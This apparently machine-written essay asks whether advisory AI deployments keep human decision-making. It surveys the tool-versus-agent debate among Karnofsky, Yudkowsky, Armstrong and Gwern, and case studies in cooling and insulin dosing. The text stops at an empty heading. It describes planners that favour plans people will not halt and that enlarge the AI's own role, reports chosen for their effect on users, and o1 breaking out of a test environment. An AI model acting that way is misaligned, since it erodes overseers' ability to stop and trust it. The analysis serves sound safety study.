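# Do advisory-only AI deployments stay advisory under economic and convenience pressure?

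## What counts as an advisory deployment, and how one stops being advisory

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators vetted and carried out each recommendation. Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that an AI system now controlled the cooling directly, after operators had reported that implementing the advice took too much effort.

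Many AI systems are first deployed as advisers. The system reads data and makes recommendations, and a person decides what to do and does it. This arrangement appeals partly for safety, since a mistaken recommendation changes nothing until somebody acts on it. But it may not last, because carrying out advice takes time and the software could often perform the last step itself. Unless we define what counts as an adviser and when a system stops being one, it is hard to judge whether advisers tend to gain the power to act.

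An advisory deployment is an AI system in use that can read and recommend but cannot itself change anything outside its own output. It normally has read access, which is permission to obtain data from a system without changing it. It does not have write access, which is permission to change something outside the AI system, for example by editing a file, sending a message, making a payment or adjusting a valve. A system can easily have read access without write access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that can read the posts on a social media site but has no permission to publish any.

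Other recent schemes draw the line in nearly the same place. At the second-lowest of the five levels in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a system may analyse, explain, recommend and draft a proposed action, but it cannot itself cause a consequential effect. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes its lowest levels in similar terms and adds that flawed output may still influence the people who read it. An advisory system can therefore cause harm, but only through the decisions people make.

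### How a language model acts

The definition applies to a deployment, not to a model. For large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this is because the model produces text, and text alone does not send an email or move money. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The model can emit a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies the details the function needs. Software around the model reads the request, runs the function and passes the result back.

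OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide from the maker of ChatGPT, breaks the exchange into five steps. Take a shop that uses a model to help its customer-service clerks:

1. The shop's application sends the model a question, along with a list of functions the model may request. One function might look up a customer's account, and another might issue a refund for a lost order.
2. The model replies with a tool call.
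3. The application runs the code for that function.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model gives its answer, or makes another call and the cycle repeats.

The first and third steps determine whether this assistant is an adviser. If the list contains only the account lookup, the assistant can report that a refund looks due, but a clerk has to issue it. Once the shop adds the refund function, with the code and credentials it needs, the same model can pay out money without any retraining. The change may take only a few lines of configuration.

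It also matters whose computers run a tool. Most tools run inside the deploying organisation's own application, which can inspect a call before executing it. Anthropic runs a few, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application can usually inspect those calls only after they have finished.

An action tool is a function an AI model can call that changes an external system. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools. The borders between these categories are not always obvious. Stein used a taxonomy from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which logging in to a website, running code, placing a phone call and handing work to another AI agent all count as action, while keeping a memory counts as reasoning.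 Stein used a language model to sort the tools, and 14 people who labelled 100 tools each agreed with it 81% of the time. That seems accurate enough for counting tools in bulk, but classifying a particular deployment still requires checking what each function does.

Many applications show an approval prompt before executing a tool call, asking a person to allow that specific action. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and functions, a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but each application chooses how to arrange this. Developers can also label their tools, and an application may skip the prompt for a tool labeled "read-only" or show a warning for one labeled "destructive". The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stress that these labels are hints, because a tool marked read-only can still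 delete the user's files.

A deployment that asks permission before every action already has write access and can use it once a person approves, so it is not advisory. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) does not separate the two kinds of deployment. It defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and even at the lowest level the agent may carry out an action it has suggested once the user approves. That suits the paper's purpose of designing interaction between users and agents, but it does not mark the step from advising to having write access, which matters for whether advisory deployments stay advisory.

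### The scale of automation

Engineers were ranking divisions of labour between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a ten-level scale while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it in the form that later writers mostly use. In paraphrase:

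| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Takes advice, decides and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Takes advice, decides and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes advice, decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves each action |
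| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Watches and can stop it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Hears afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Hears afterwards, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines | May never hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Has no part |

Advisory deployments occupy levels 2 to 4, because at level 4 the person still has to perform the one action the computer suggests. At level 5 the person only has to agree, and the computer performs it. A supervisor who can stop the system is harder to place than the table suggests. At level 6 the person is warned early enough to stop an action before it happens. A supervisor who only sees actions scroll past in a live log is at level 7, even with a button that halts the next one.

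*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, uses the common shorthand for these positions. A person who approves each action is in the loop, one who monitors is on the loop, and one who gets a summary later is out of the loop. Ghanem argues that people tend to move from one position to the next, partly because they stop checking a system that is usually right, and partly because approval is slow compared with a machine that finishes in seconds. Ghanem's own five-level scale, adapted from the 2000 model, has a level named "Advisory", at which the machine proposes and a person decides and acts. Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight come from confusing approval of each action with supervision within preset limits. The question of whether advisory systems stay advisory concerns the step below that, where the machine first gets the means to act.

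Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. An advisory system may fully automate the first two and most of the third, but leave the fourth entirely to a person.

Critics of the ten-level scale objected that a single line implies more automation always means less human control. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels. The objection has some force for advisory systems, because what a system can change is separate from how long it runs without a person. Stein calls what a system can do its action space, which depends on its tools, and treats autonomy as a matter of how someone has configured the system. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background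 all day with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user. The calculator agent is still advisory, but the second agent is not if any of its tools can write data, even though it asks often.

### Three routes out of advice

The most obvious route is a grant of write access. Somebody adds an action tool, a credential or a connection to the controls, as happened with Google's cooling. A grant has a date and usually an owner, and it tends to leave a trace in the configuration. It can also come in stages. The shop might let its assistant save draft replies, then issue refunds under ten pounds, then issue all refunds but the largest. Autonomy creep is a gradual increase in what an AI system may do without a person's decision, usually through many small changes. It can continue well after the first grant, as the organisation removes one approval prompt after another.

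With nominal approval, the permissions stay the same and a person still signs off, but they no longer check what they are signing. Suppose the shop's clerk issues every refund the assistant recommends and has stopped opening the customer's account. The deployment is still advisory by the strict definition, since the assistant cannot pay anyone, but in practice the clerk does little more than enter what it recommends. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents whose user acts as approver. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to produce some result has risks similar to those of an agent that needs none. Detecting nominal approval takes evidence about people, such as how long they spend on each case and how often they refuse, because a record of permissions will not reveal it.

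The organisation may also replace the adviser with a different product that acts. The clerk then no longer makes the decision, even though the adviser had only read access until it was retired. Researchers who track products will probably miss this kind of replacement, and those who track workplaces may mistake it for a grant of write access to the old system.

The difference matters for keeping a system advisory, because a technical lock prevents anyone from granting the system write access but doesn't help when a clerk has stopped reading its advice. The lock may even make replacement more attractive, since someone still has to carry out the advice.

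### One deployment, a product line, a whole market

The claim that AI advisers are turning into agents can refer to a deployment, a product line or a market. A deployment is one installation, with particular permissions in a particular organisation. A product line is what a vendor offers under one name through successive versions. A market is all the products of a kind that people use. Any of the three can shift from advising to acting without the others doing so.

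A vendor can offer write access that some customers decline, so we can infer little about a given installation from what the product is able to do. The code-hosting service GitHub, for example, has a read-only mode, and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol put the share of users who switch it on at about 17%. Similarly, Gamble and Gao reported direct control of cooling in "multiple" data centres, so it is unclear how many others still ran on recommendations.

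Deployments can also gain tools before vendors offer them. Stein notes that an unofficial connector to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Dating the change from the vendors' announcements would therefore put it months too late for the earliest users.

Market-level evidence is the easiest to over-read, because the share of deployments that can act can rise without any adviser gaining write access. Stein found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool use, measured by downloads, between November 2024 and February 2026. New deployments alone could produce a rise like this. Suppose a market has 100 deployments, of which 27 can act and 73 only advise. If none of them changes but 900 new deployments arrive, 623 of which can act, then 650 of the 1,000 deployments,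 or 65%, can now act.

The market figure can also stay the same while many advisers convert. If 40 of the 73 advisers in the original 100 deployments gain write access, 67 deployments can act. If 148 new advisers then enter the market, the acting share is 67 out of 248, or 27% again, even though more than half of the original advisers have converted.

Stein's method cannot separate these cases, as Stein acknowledges. The study recorded the tools of each MCP server (a program that makes a set of tools available to a model) only once, on 1 October 2025 for servers created before that month and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. The rise from 27% to 65% therefore reflects changes in which servers people downloaded, not changes in the servers themselves. Some of those downloads will have gone into new agents, while others will have added an action tool to an assistant that could previously only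 read, which is a full grant of write access. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need the permissions of the same deployments at two different dates.

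## The argument over tool AI and agent AI

The worry that advisory AI systems will turn into agents predates today's AI products. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute studied the danger that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's, would pursue the wrong goals with disastrous results. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected the simpler option of building AI that gives advice and leaves people to act on it.

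Tool AI works out which action is best and reports it to a person, while agent AI also carries the action out. Several writers have argued that tools would tend to become agents. Some of their reasons apply to any office that uses a chatbot, while others apply only to machines far more capable than their users.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

In a 2012 essay, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely consequences and the other options that scored well.

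Karnofsky had already sketched the tool as a few lines of code for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who was sympathetic to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the emails. The program works like this:

1. It turns the user's request into a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score.
2. For each possible action a, it uses the data D to predict an outcome, f(a, D), and scores that outcome.
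3. It keeps the action with the highest score, a* = argmax U(f(a, D)).
4. It reports a* and displays what would probably follow from it.

An agent differs from a tool only in the last line of its program, where it executes the chosen action, a*, instead of reporting it. Karnofsky found this reassuring because a programmer who can separate choosing an action from executing it can leave out the execution.

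Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to see another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such software to trick anyone. He thought tools should be the "default picture" of AGI, since nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He also thought, less confidently, that intelligence involves scoring possible actions before taking any of them.

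In the emails, Karnofsky also predicted that software would only give advice until people connected it to something that acts, and that they wouldn't do this until they were very confident it was safe. Google Maps would not drive anyone's car unless the owner hooked the car up to it, which he called neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. His forecast allows advisers to become agents, but only after there is evidence that they are safe. His 2012 essay even presents a form of autonomy creep as sensible engineering, suggesting that once particular steps of human review had proved to work as intended, developers could let the system skip them and so give it more freedom to collect data.

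Tallinn objected that a pure adviser would be unstable, because anyone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the adviser and carries out its advice. Karnofsky accepted that this would probably produce a powerful agent, but doubted that sensible people would want one. Tallinn also asked about rival groups, each under pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it mattered little, because the first group to switch on such a system would probably gain a decisive advantage. That answer may suit an all-powerful AGI that arrives suddenly, but it applies poorly to an ordinary market in which many firms run similar software for years.

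By the end of the exchange, Karnofsky thought he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about how people would likely use a given kind of AI. That seems right to us now, and it makes much of the dispute an empirical question about deployments.

### The difficulty of explaining a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, allowed that a tool might be the best design, but he argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the line of code that reports the chosen action hides a hard problem. A planner cannot show its user everything it has computed, so it has to select an explanation, which requires some measure of how good an explanation is. If that measure depends on what the user will come to believe, the system has to model the user and pick the message that scores best, so reporting becomes an action that the system optimises.

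A system can go wrong whether it favours reports that turn out to be accurate or reports that lead to good outcomes. If it favours accuracy, it may give a report that comes true because the user believes it. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies, which makes the report accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the system favours good outcomes, it may tell the user something false when acting on the falsehood produces what the system counts as good.

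Software that fills in a fixed template, such as a route planner, largely avoids this problem. Systems that learn from people's approval are more exposed to it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, notes that the people who rated answers for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 easily fell for fluent but wrong text.

Yudkowsky next argued that people cannot verify many plans even when the system hides nothing. If a player asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn should move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI claims that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. But some answers are hard to find and easy to check, and a user who gets one from an adviser still has a real decision to make. When checking an answer takes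 as much work as producing it, the user mostly has to trust it.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, thought the summary was nearly the whole problem. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) pointed out that a very capable planner might propose funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and that readers would depend on the planner's own summary to learn where this led. Plans that people would halt partway achieve little and score badly, so the highest-scoring plans would be ones that people do not want to stop, or not until it is too late. Armstrong still rated a tool slightly safer than a free agent, because people would stop a plan that began with obvious killings.

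Some commenters replied that Armstrong had assumed an AI whose reasoning nobody could inspect. Karnofsky had assumed that people could inspect it, but he later moved away from that view. Karnofsky (2016) announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. One is that modern machine learning seems to make this kind of transparency extremely hard to achieve.

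### When the best plan is to let the AI act

*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) considers a tool AI that must find the best plan for achieving some goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might simply arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

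The argument requires the tool to consider changes to its own role among the possible actions, but it does not require the tool to want anything, despite the title. A route planner chooses among roads, so it cannot recommend that anyone let it steer the car. A general assistant asked to cut the cost of handling refunds might reasonably suggest that it issue them itself. Someone would still have to accept the suggestion, and people can have the same idea without the assistant.

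One commenter suggested that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent, because doing so would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. Another commenter worried that people would gradually turn a tool into an agent, because each small step would look sensible at the time. That worry does not depend on superhuman planning, and it describes ordinary workplaces better than Armstrong's argument does.

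### The commercial argument

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's view that tools were the natural form of software. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking permission. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without asking. People notice the software that talks to them and forget the rest. In Yudkowsky's view, designers ask for human input only where it is worthwhile, mainly for things that people can do and machines cannot yet.

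These examples show that software that takes actions is common, but most of these systems were never advisory. Engineers built the fuel controller, for instance, to control fuel. The examples therefore provide little evidence about how often existing advisory systems gain write access.

Gwern gives a reason to expect such changes. The economic half of the essay comes down to four premises:

1. People want results. A driver wants to arrive, and good directions are only a means to that.
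2. A person who vets or carries out advice adds delay and cost, and accounts for more of the total delay as the machine gets faster.
3. As the AI improves, the person corrects fewer of its errors and introduces more of their own.
4. Firms and armies compete, so those that remove the person gain on those that do not.

Gwern concludes that users will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. The best support for the third premise comes from "advanced chess", which is chess played with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs proposed moves and the players picked among them. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks, increasingly decided games. Since then, the players' role has shrunk mostly to preparing openings.

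Chess suits this argument because the rules are fixed and the winner is clear. People may remain useful for much longer where success is hard to measure or where they have information the system lacks. The fourth premise also weakens if a law binds every competitor alike. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The argument therefore gives reason to expect pressure, but whether a given advisory system gains write access depends on constraints like these.

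### Do agents also learn better?

Gwern's second claim is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. A system learns more from some data than from others, and some parts of a problem need more computation. Gwern argues that a system that can choose what to examine, how long to think and which data to request will therefore learn more from the same resources. These choices are decisions, so the methods used to train a system to act can also train it to make them. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results.

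Suppose a system must find the point between 0 and 1 at which the correct answer switches from no to yes. If it receives labelled points at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the switch to within a thousandth. If it can choose each point, it can halve the remaining interval every time, so it needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At least on toy problems like this one, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

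Gwern's larger examples include AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Training on records of human games brought it to professional level, and games against itself then made it superhuman. Gwern concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need far more computation to train. Still, Karnofsky partly agrees in his 2016 document. He writes that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, though he does not dismiss the tool approach.

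But nearly all of the choices Gwern lists take place inside the computation or during training, so they need no write access once the system is in use. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, and the finished program could advise a human player. YouTube adopted reinforcement learning for its recommendations, and a lead researcher called the result its largest improvement from a single launch in two years, but the system still only recommended videos. The learning argument therefore gives developers a reason to train advisers as agents, but gives their customers much less reason to let those advisers act. The exception is work in which the system has to try things in the world to learn, such as running experiments.

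Gwern's essay also gives a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. The agent's best strategy therefore cannot be worse than the tool's best.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible strategies, and an organisation gets whichever strategy training produced. Gwern states two of the assumptions needed for the inequality to apply to a trained agent. The agent must have enough data to learn when it should not act, and it must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. Suppose an adviser is worth 100 a day. An agent is worth 110 on 99% of days but causes a loss of 2,000 on the other 1%. Its average daily value is 0.99 × 110 − 0.01 × 2,000, or 88.9, which is less than the adviser's. A perfect agent would only give advice on the dangerous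 days, but this one has not learned to recognise them.

The proof also leaves out the value of a limit that other people can check. An auditor can more easily confirm that a system has no write access than that a system with write access will use it only when it should. The inequality also permits a tie, in which case the agent's extra freedom adds risk and no benefit.

### Designing AI without agency

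Some researchers who share the institute's fears now defend tool AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to the system) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to threaten human control. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the system's actions to calculating probabilities.

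The proposal has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. For a question X and a possible answer Y, it computes

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T),

where the sum runs over theories T. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. One predicts that an action is harmless and the other gives it a 20% chance of causing harm. The system reports 10%, whereas many existing methods could settle on one theory and ignore the other.

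This is partly an answer to Yudkowsky. Each well-posed question has a single correct probability, so in principle the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which prevents a prediction from making itself true. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot store a plan from one question to the next. Simpler theories also start with higher probability, which counts against hidden goals. Ten extra bits of agent-like instructions would cut a theory's starting probability by a factor of 1,024.

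Gwern's argument also has a partial answer. The system could suggest the experiments it would learn most from, and people could run them. It would then get much of the benefit of choosing its own data without write access, though it would have to wait for people to do the work.

The Scientist AI is a research plan. Real systems would only approximate the correct probabilities, and as of early 2025 researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular domains. Bengio and colleagues also accept nearly the same objection Tallinn raised, that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do, executing the answers with other software and feeding back the results. They propose having a second copy of the system screen questions and answers for danger, but say technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

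One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The model would still only output a probability. But if software enforces the risk threshold, no person decides whether the action goes ahead, and the deployment is no longer advisory.

The obvious objection is that competitors will build agents anyway. Karnofsky treated developers who raced to release agents as greedy exceptions whom security measures should stop. Bengio and colleagues consider the race normal, writing that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope it will be easier if a safer design offers many of the same benefits. This seems plausible for scientific questions, where users mostly want an answer,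 but less convincing for tasks such as booking travel or paying invoices, where users want the system to act.

Yudkowsky's side has not changed its position. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), from the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It adds that training for effectiveness itself makes models behave more like agents, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That is evidence of initiative, but o1 could already run commands, and a model with no tools could only have described the fix.

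### What each side predicted

None of these writers forecast what share of advisory deployments would gain write access, or how soon, but their arguments imply expectations that could be tested against evidence.

| Source | Expectation about deployments | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Tallinn (Karnofsky's view) | People connect AI to controls only once they are very confident it is safe | Many grants of write access on thin evidence of safety |
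| Yudkowsky | Software that only suggests is the exception, found mainly where machines still need human help | Advisers that stay common after machines can do the whole task |
| Armstrong | Capable planners favour plans that give the AI a larger role | Capable planners that rarely recommend this |
| Gwern | Users prefer agents unless they are considerably worse, though law and fear may delay them | Competitors that keep people in charge, with no such barrier, and lose nothing |
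| Bengio and colleagues | Competition selects for more agentic systems unless there is coordination | Developers that hold back without any agreement |

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, members of the forum LessWrong discussed whether Karnofsky or Gwern had been right. The member who opened the discussion credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as possible. That judgment was early and based on the direction of the market. The later rise in action tools that Stein measured also supports Gwern's prediction. Neither the discussion nor Stein's data shows how many existing advisory systems gained write access.

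Karnofsky's and Gwern's arguments both allow for an advisory AI to be given write access later. They disagree about whether the timing depends on confidence in the system's safety or on the burden of keeping a person involved. Google's cooling system fits both explanations. Operators vetted its recommendations before Google gave an AI system direct control, as Karnofsky would expect, but they had also complained about the effort involved, as Gwern would expect. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how much evidence of safety an organisation had when it made the change, and whether it would have waited longer if the advice had been easier to carry out.

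## Physical systems that went from giving advice to taking control

Software for data-centre cooling, insulin dosing and aircraft collision avoidance once only advised people, but in many installations it now acts directly. The records from these three fields show fairly well who wanted the change, what replaced human approval, and how the systems performed afterwards. They also help answer whether advisory systems are given direct control because people trust them or because carrying out their advice is a burden, a question on which Karnofsky and Gwern differ.

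### Data-centre cooling

Google's 2016 advisory system for data centre cooling used neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain that one group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting would not push the plant outside its limits.

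The operators found this advice laborious to carry out and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators had still learned some useful practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. This account comes from the developers, who don't report how many hours the work took.

Every five minutes, the system that replaced the advisory one takes a snapshot of the sensor readings and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions in which it has low confidence, picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits, and sends it from the cloud to the data centre. The local control system checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out.

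The AI makes 288 rounds of decisions a day, and nobody approves them one by one. Operators set limits in advance, and software enforces them both in the cloud and on site. If the AI breaks a limit, the plant switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the fixed rules that most industrial automation uses. This is roughly level 7 on the ten-level scale, since the operators supervise a system that acts without waiting for them.

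Savings rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They had confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range "as the technology matures". The system was therefore meant to gain more control after it first received write access. A wider range would need no new credential or connection, so a record of permissions might not show the change.

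The 2016 system had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, which makes direct control look worse than advice. But the two figures measure different things:

| | 2016, advice | 2018, direct control |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Energy used for cooling | Energy used per unit of cooling delivered |
| Compared with | The same site with the recommendations switched off | Performance before AI control |
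| Where | One live data centre | Multiple data centres |
| Period | Test periods, illustrated by one typical day | A trailing twelve-month average |

The 2016 announcement also reports a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, which is the part of PUE above 1. A cut of that size would lower a building's PUE from 1.20 to 1.17. None of these figures compares advice with direct control on the same plant over the same period, so we cannot tell from them whether removing the operator raised or lowered the savings.

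Later trials with Trane, which supplies building-management systems, were better designed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a related system at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran each site's cooling plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand.

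These trials compared one automatic controller with another, so they are not another case of an adviser gaining write access. Luo and colleagues call the AI's outputs "recommendations", but the building's software accepted them without a person's approval if they passed its safety checks, so the word alone is a poor guide to whether a deployment is advisory.

The trials are more informative about what it takes to replace human approval with limits. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they found it very hard to list every such situation in advance. Some combinations of rules left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too, and the researchers had to revise them with Trane. An operator who vets each recommendation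 can apply unwritten knowledge case by case, but an automatic system has only the knowledge that people have managed to write down.

Luo and colleagues also found that direct control produced better training data. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so models trained on its records often learned to ignore those settings. Data from the AI's period in control was much more varied, so in this unusual case write access helped the system learn.

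It is unclear how far any of this has spread. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, classes the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. Rawat also does not count Google's own cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind or Google, describe its core algorithm as similar to their own. Whether the system uses reinforcement learning does not affect who controls the plant.

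### Glucose monitors and insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it themselves. Too little insulin causes lasting damage, and too much can kill within hours. A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood glucose every few minutes from a sensor under the skin. It advises only in a limited sense, because it reports the level and trend and sounds an alarm, but the patient decides on the dose.

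The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first approved real-time glucose monitors only as a supplement to finger-prick blood tests. Patients who saw a worrying reading were supposed to do a finger-prick test and base their insulin dose on the result. In December 2016, the agency let patients dose directly from the readings of one monitor, the Dexcom G5, which many were already doing. The decision did not give the monitor control over insulin delivery, but users no longer had to confirm its readings with a finger-prick test before dosing.

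*REPLACE-BG* (Aleppo et al., 2017) tested the practice in 226 adults with well-controlled diabetes. Over six months, those who dosed from the monitor alone spent as much time in the target glucose range as those who also confirmed readings with finger-pricks. The extra check seems to have added little for this group, but the trial excluded people at high risk of severe low glucose, for whom a wrong reading would matter most.

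In the United States, regulators approved some automatic insulin dosing before they trusted sensor readings enough to let patients dose from them. In 2013 the FDA approved a Medtronic pump that could suspend insulin when the sensor reading fell too low. In September 2016, three months before the Dexcom decision, it approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which adjusts the background flow of insulin every five minutes. The 670G's own sensor was still labeled as requiring a finger-prick to confirm a reading before patients chose a dose themselves.

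The 670G pump makes small changes to insulin delivery within set bounds and can correct most errors at the next reading, whereas a patient cannot take back a large dose injected for a meal. Patients using the 670G still had to enter their carbohydrates and request insulin for meals, so engineers call the design a hybrid closed loop.

Some patients automated their insulin delivery without waiting for approval. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, feared sleeping through the alarms on her glucose monitor, so in 2013 she made them louder. She and Scott Leibrand then wrote software that predicted her glucose and recommended what to do, and she carried out the recommendations by hand. In December 2014 they connected the software to her insulin pump. They published the design in 2015 as OpenAPS, and other patients built their own versions.

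Lewis's system is the clearest example in this section of advice turning into control, because the same user had the same software first as an adviser and then as a controller. The software could control the pump because certain older Medtronic models had a security weakness that let them accept radio commands from other devices. Patients could judge the system from their own experience, but not from a large trial. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised combinations of devices after one patient's setup had delivered repeated overdoses of insulin.

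Randomised trials later supported automatic dosing, including the patients' version of it:

- Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, followed 168 people. Those with automatic dosing went from 61% of the day in the target range to 71%. The control group, who had a sensor and a pump but made the decisions themselves, stayed at 59%. After adjustment the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.
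- Burnside and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a system built on the OpenAPS algorithm with 97 children and adults. After 24 weeks its users spent 14 percentage points more of the day in range than the control group, again after adjustment.

These trials provide the comparison missing for Google's cooling. Both groups had the readings, and they differed mainly in whether software or a person made the routine adjustments. The software did better on average, at least among people who were willing to join a trial and had support from its staff.

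The 670G has worked less smoothly in ordinary use. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal et al., 2019) followed 79 people who had started using its automatic mode. About a third gave it up within a year, most often because of trouble with the sensor. Users can evidently take back control when supervising the machine becomes a burden.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

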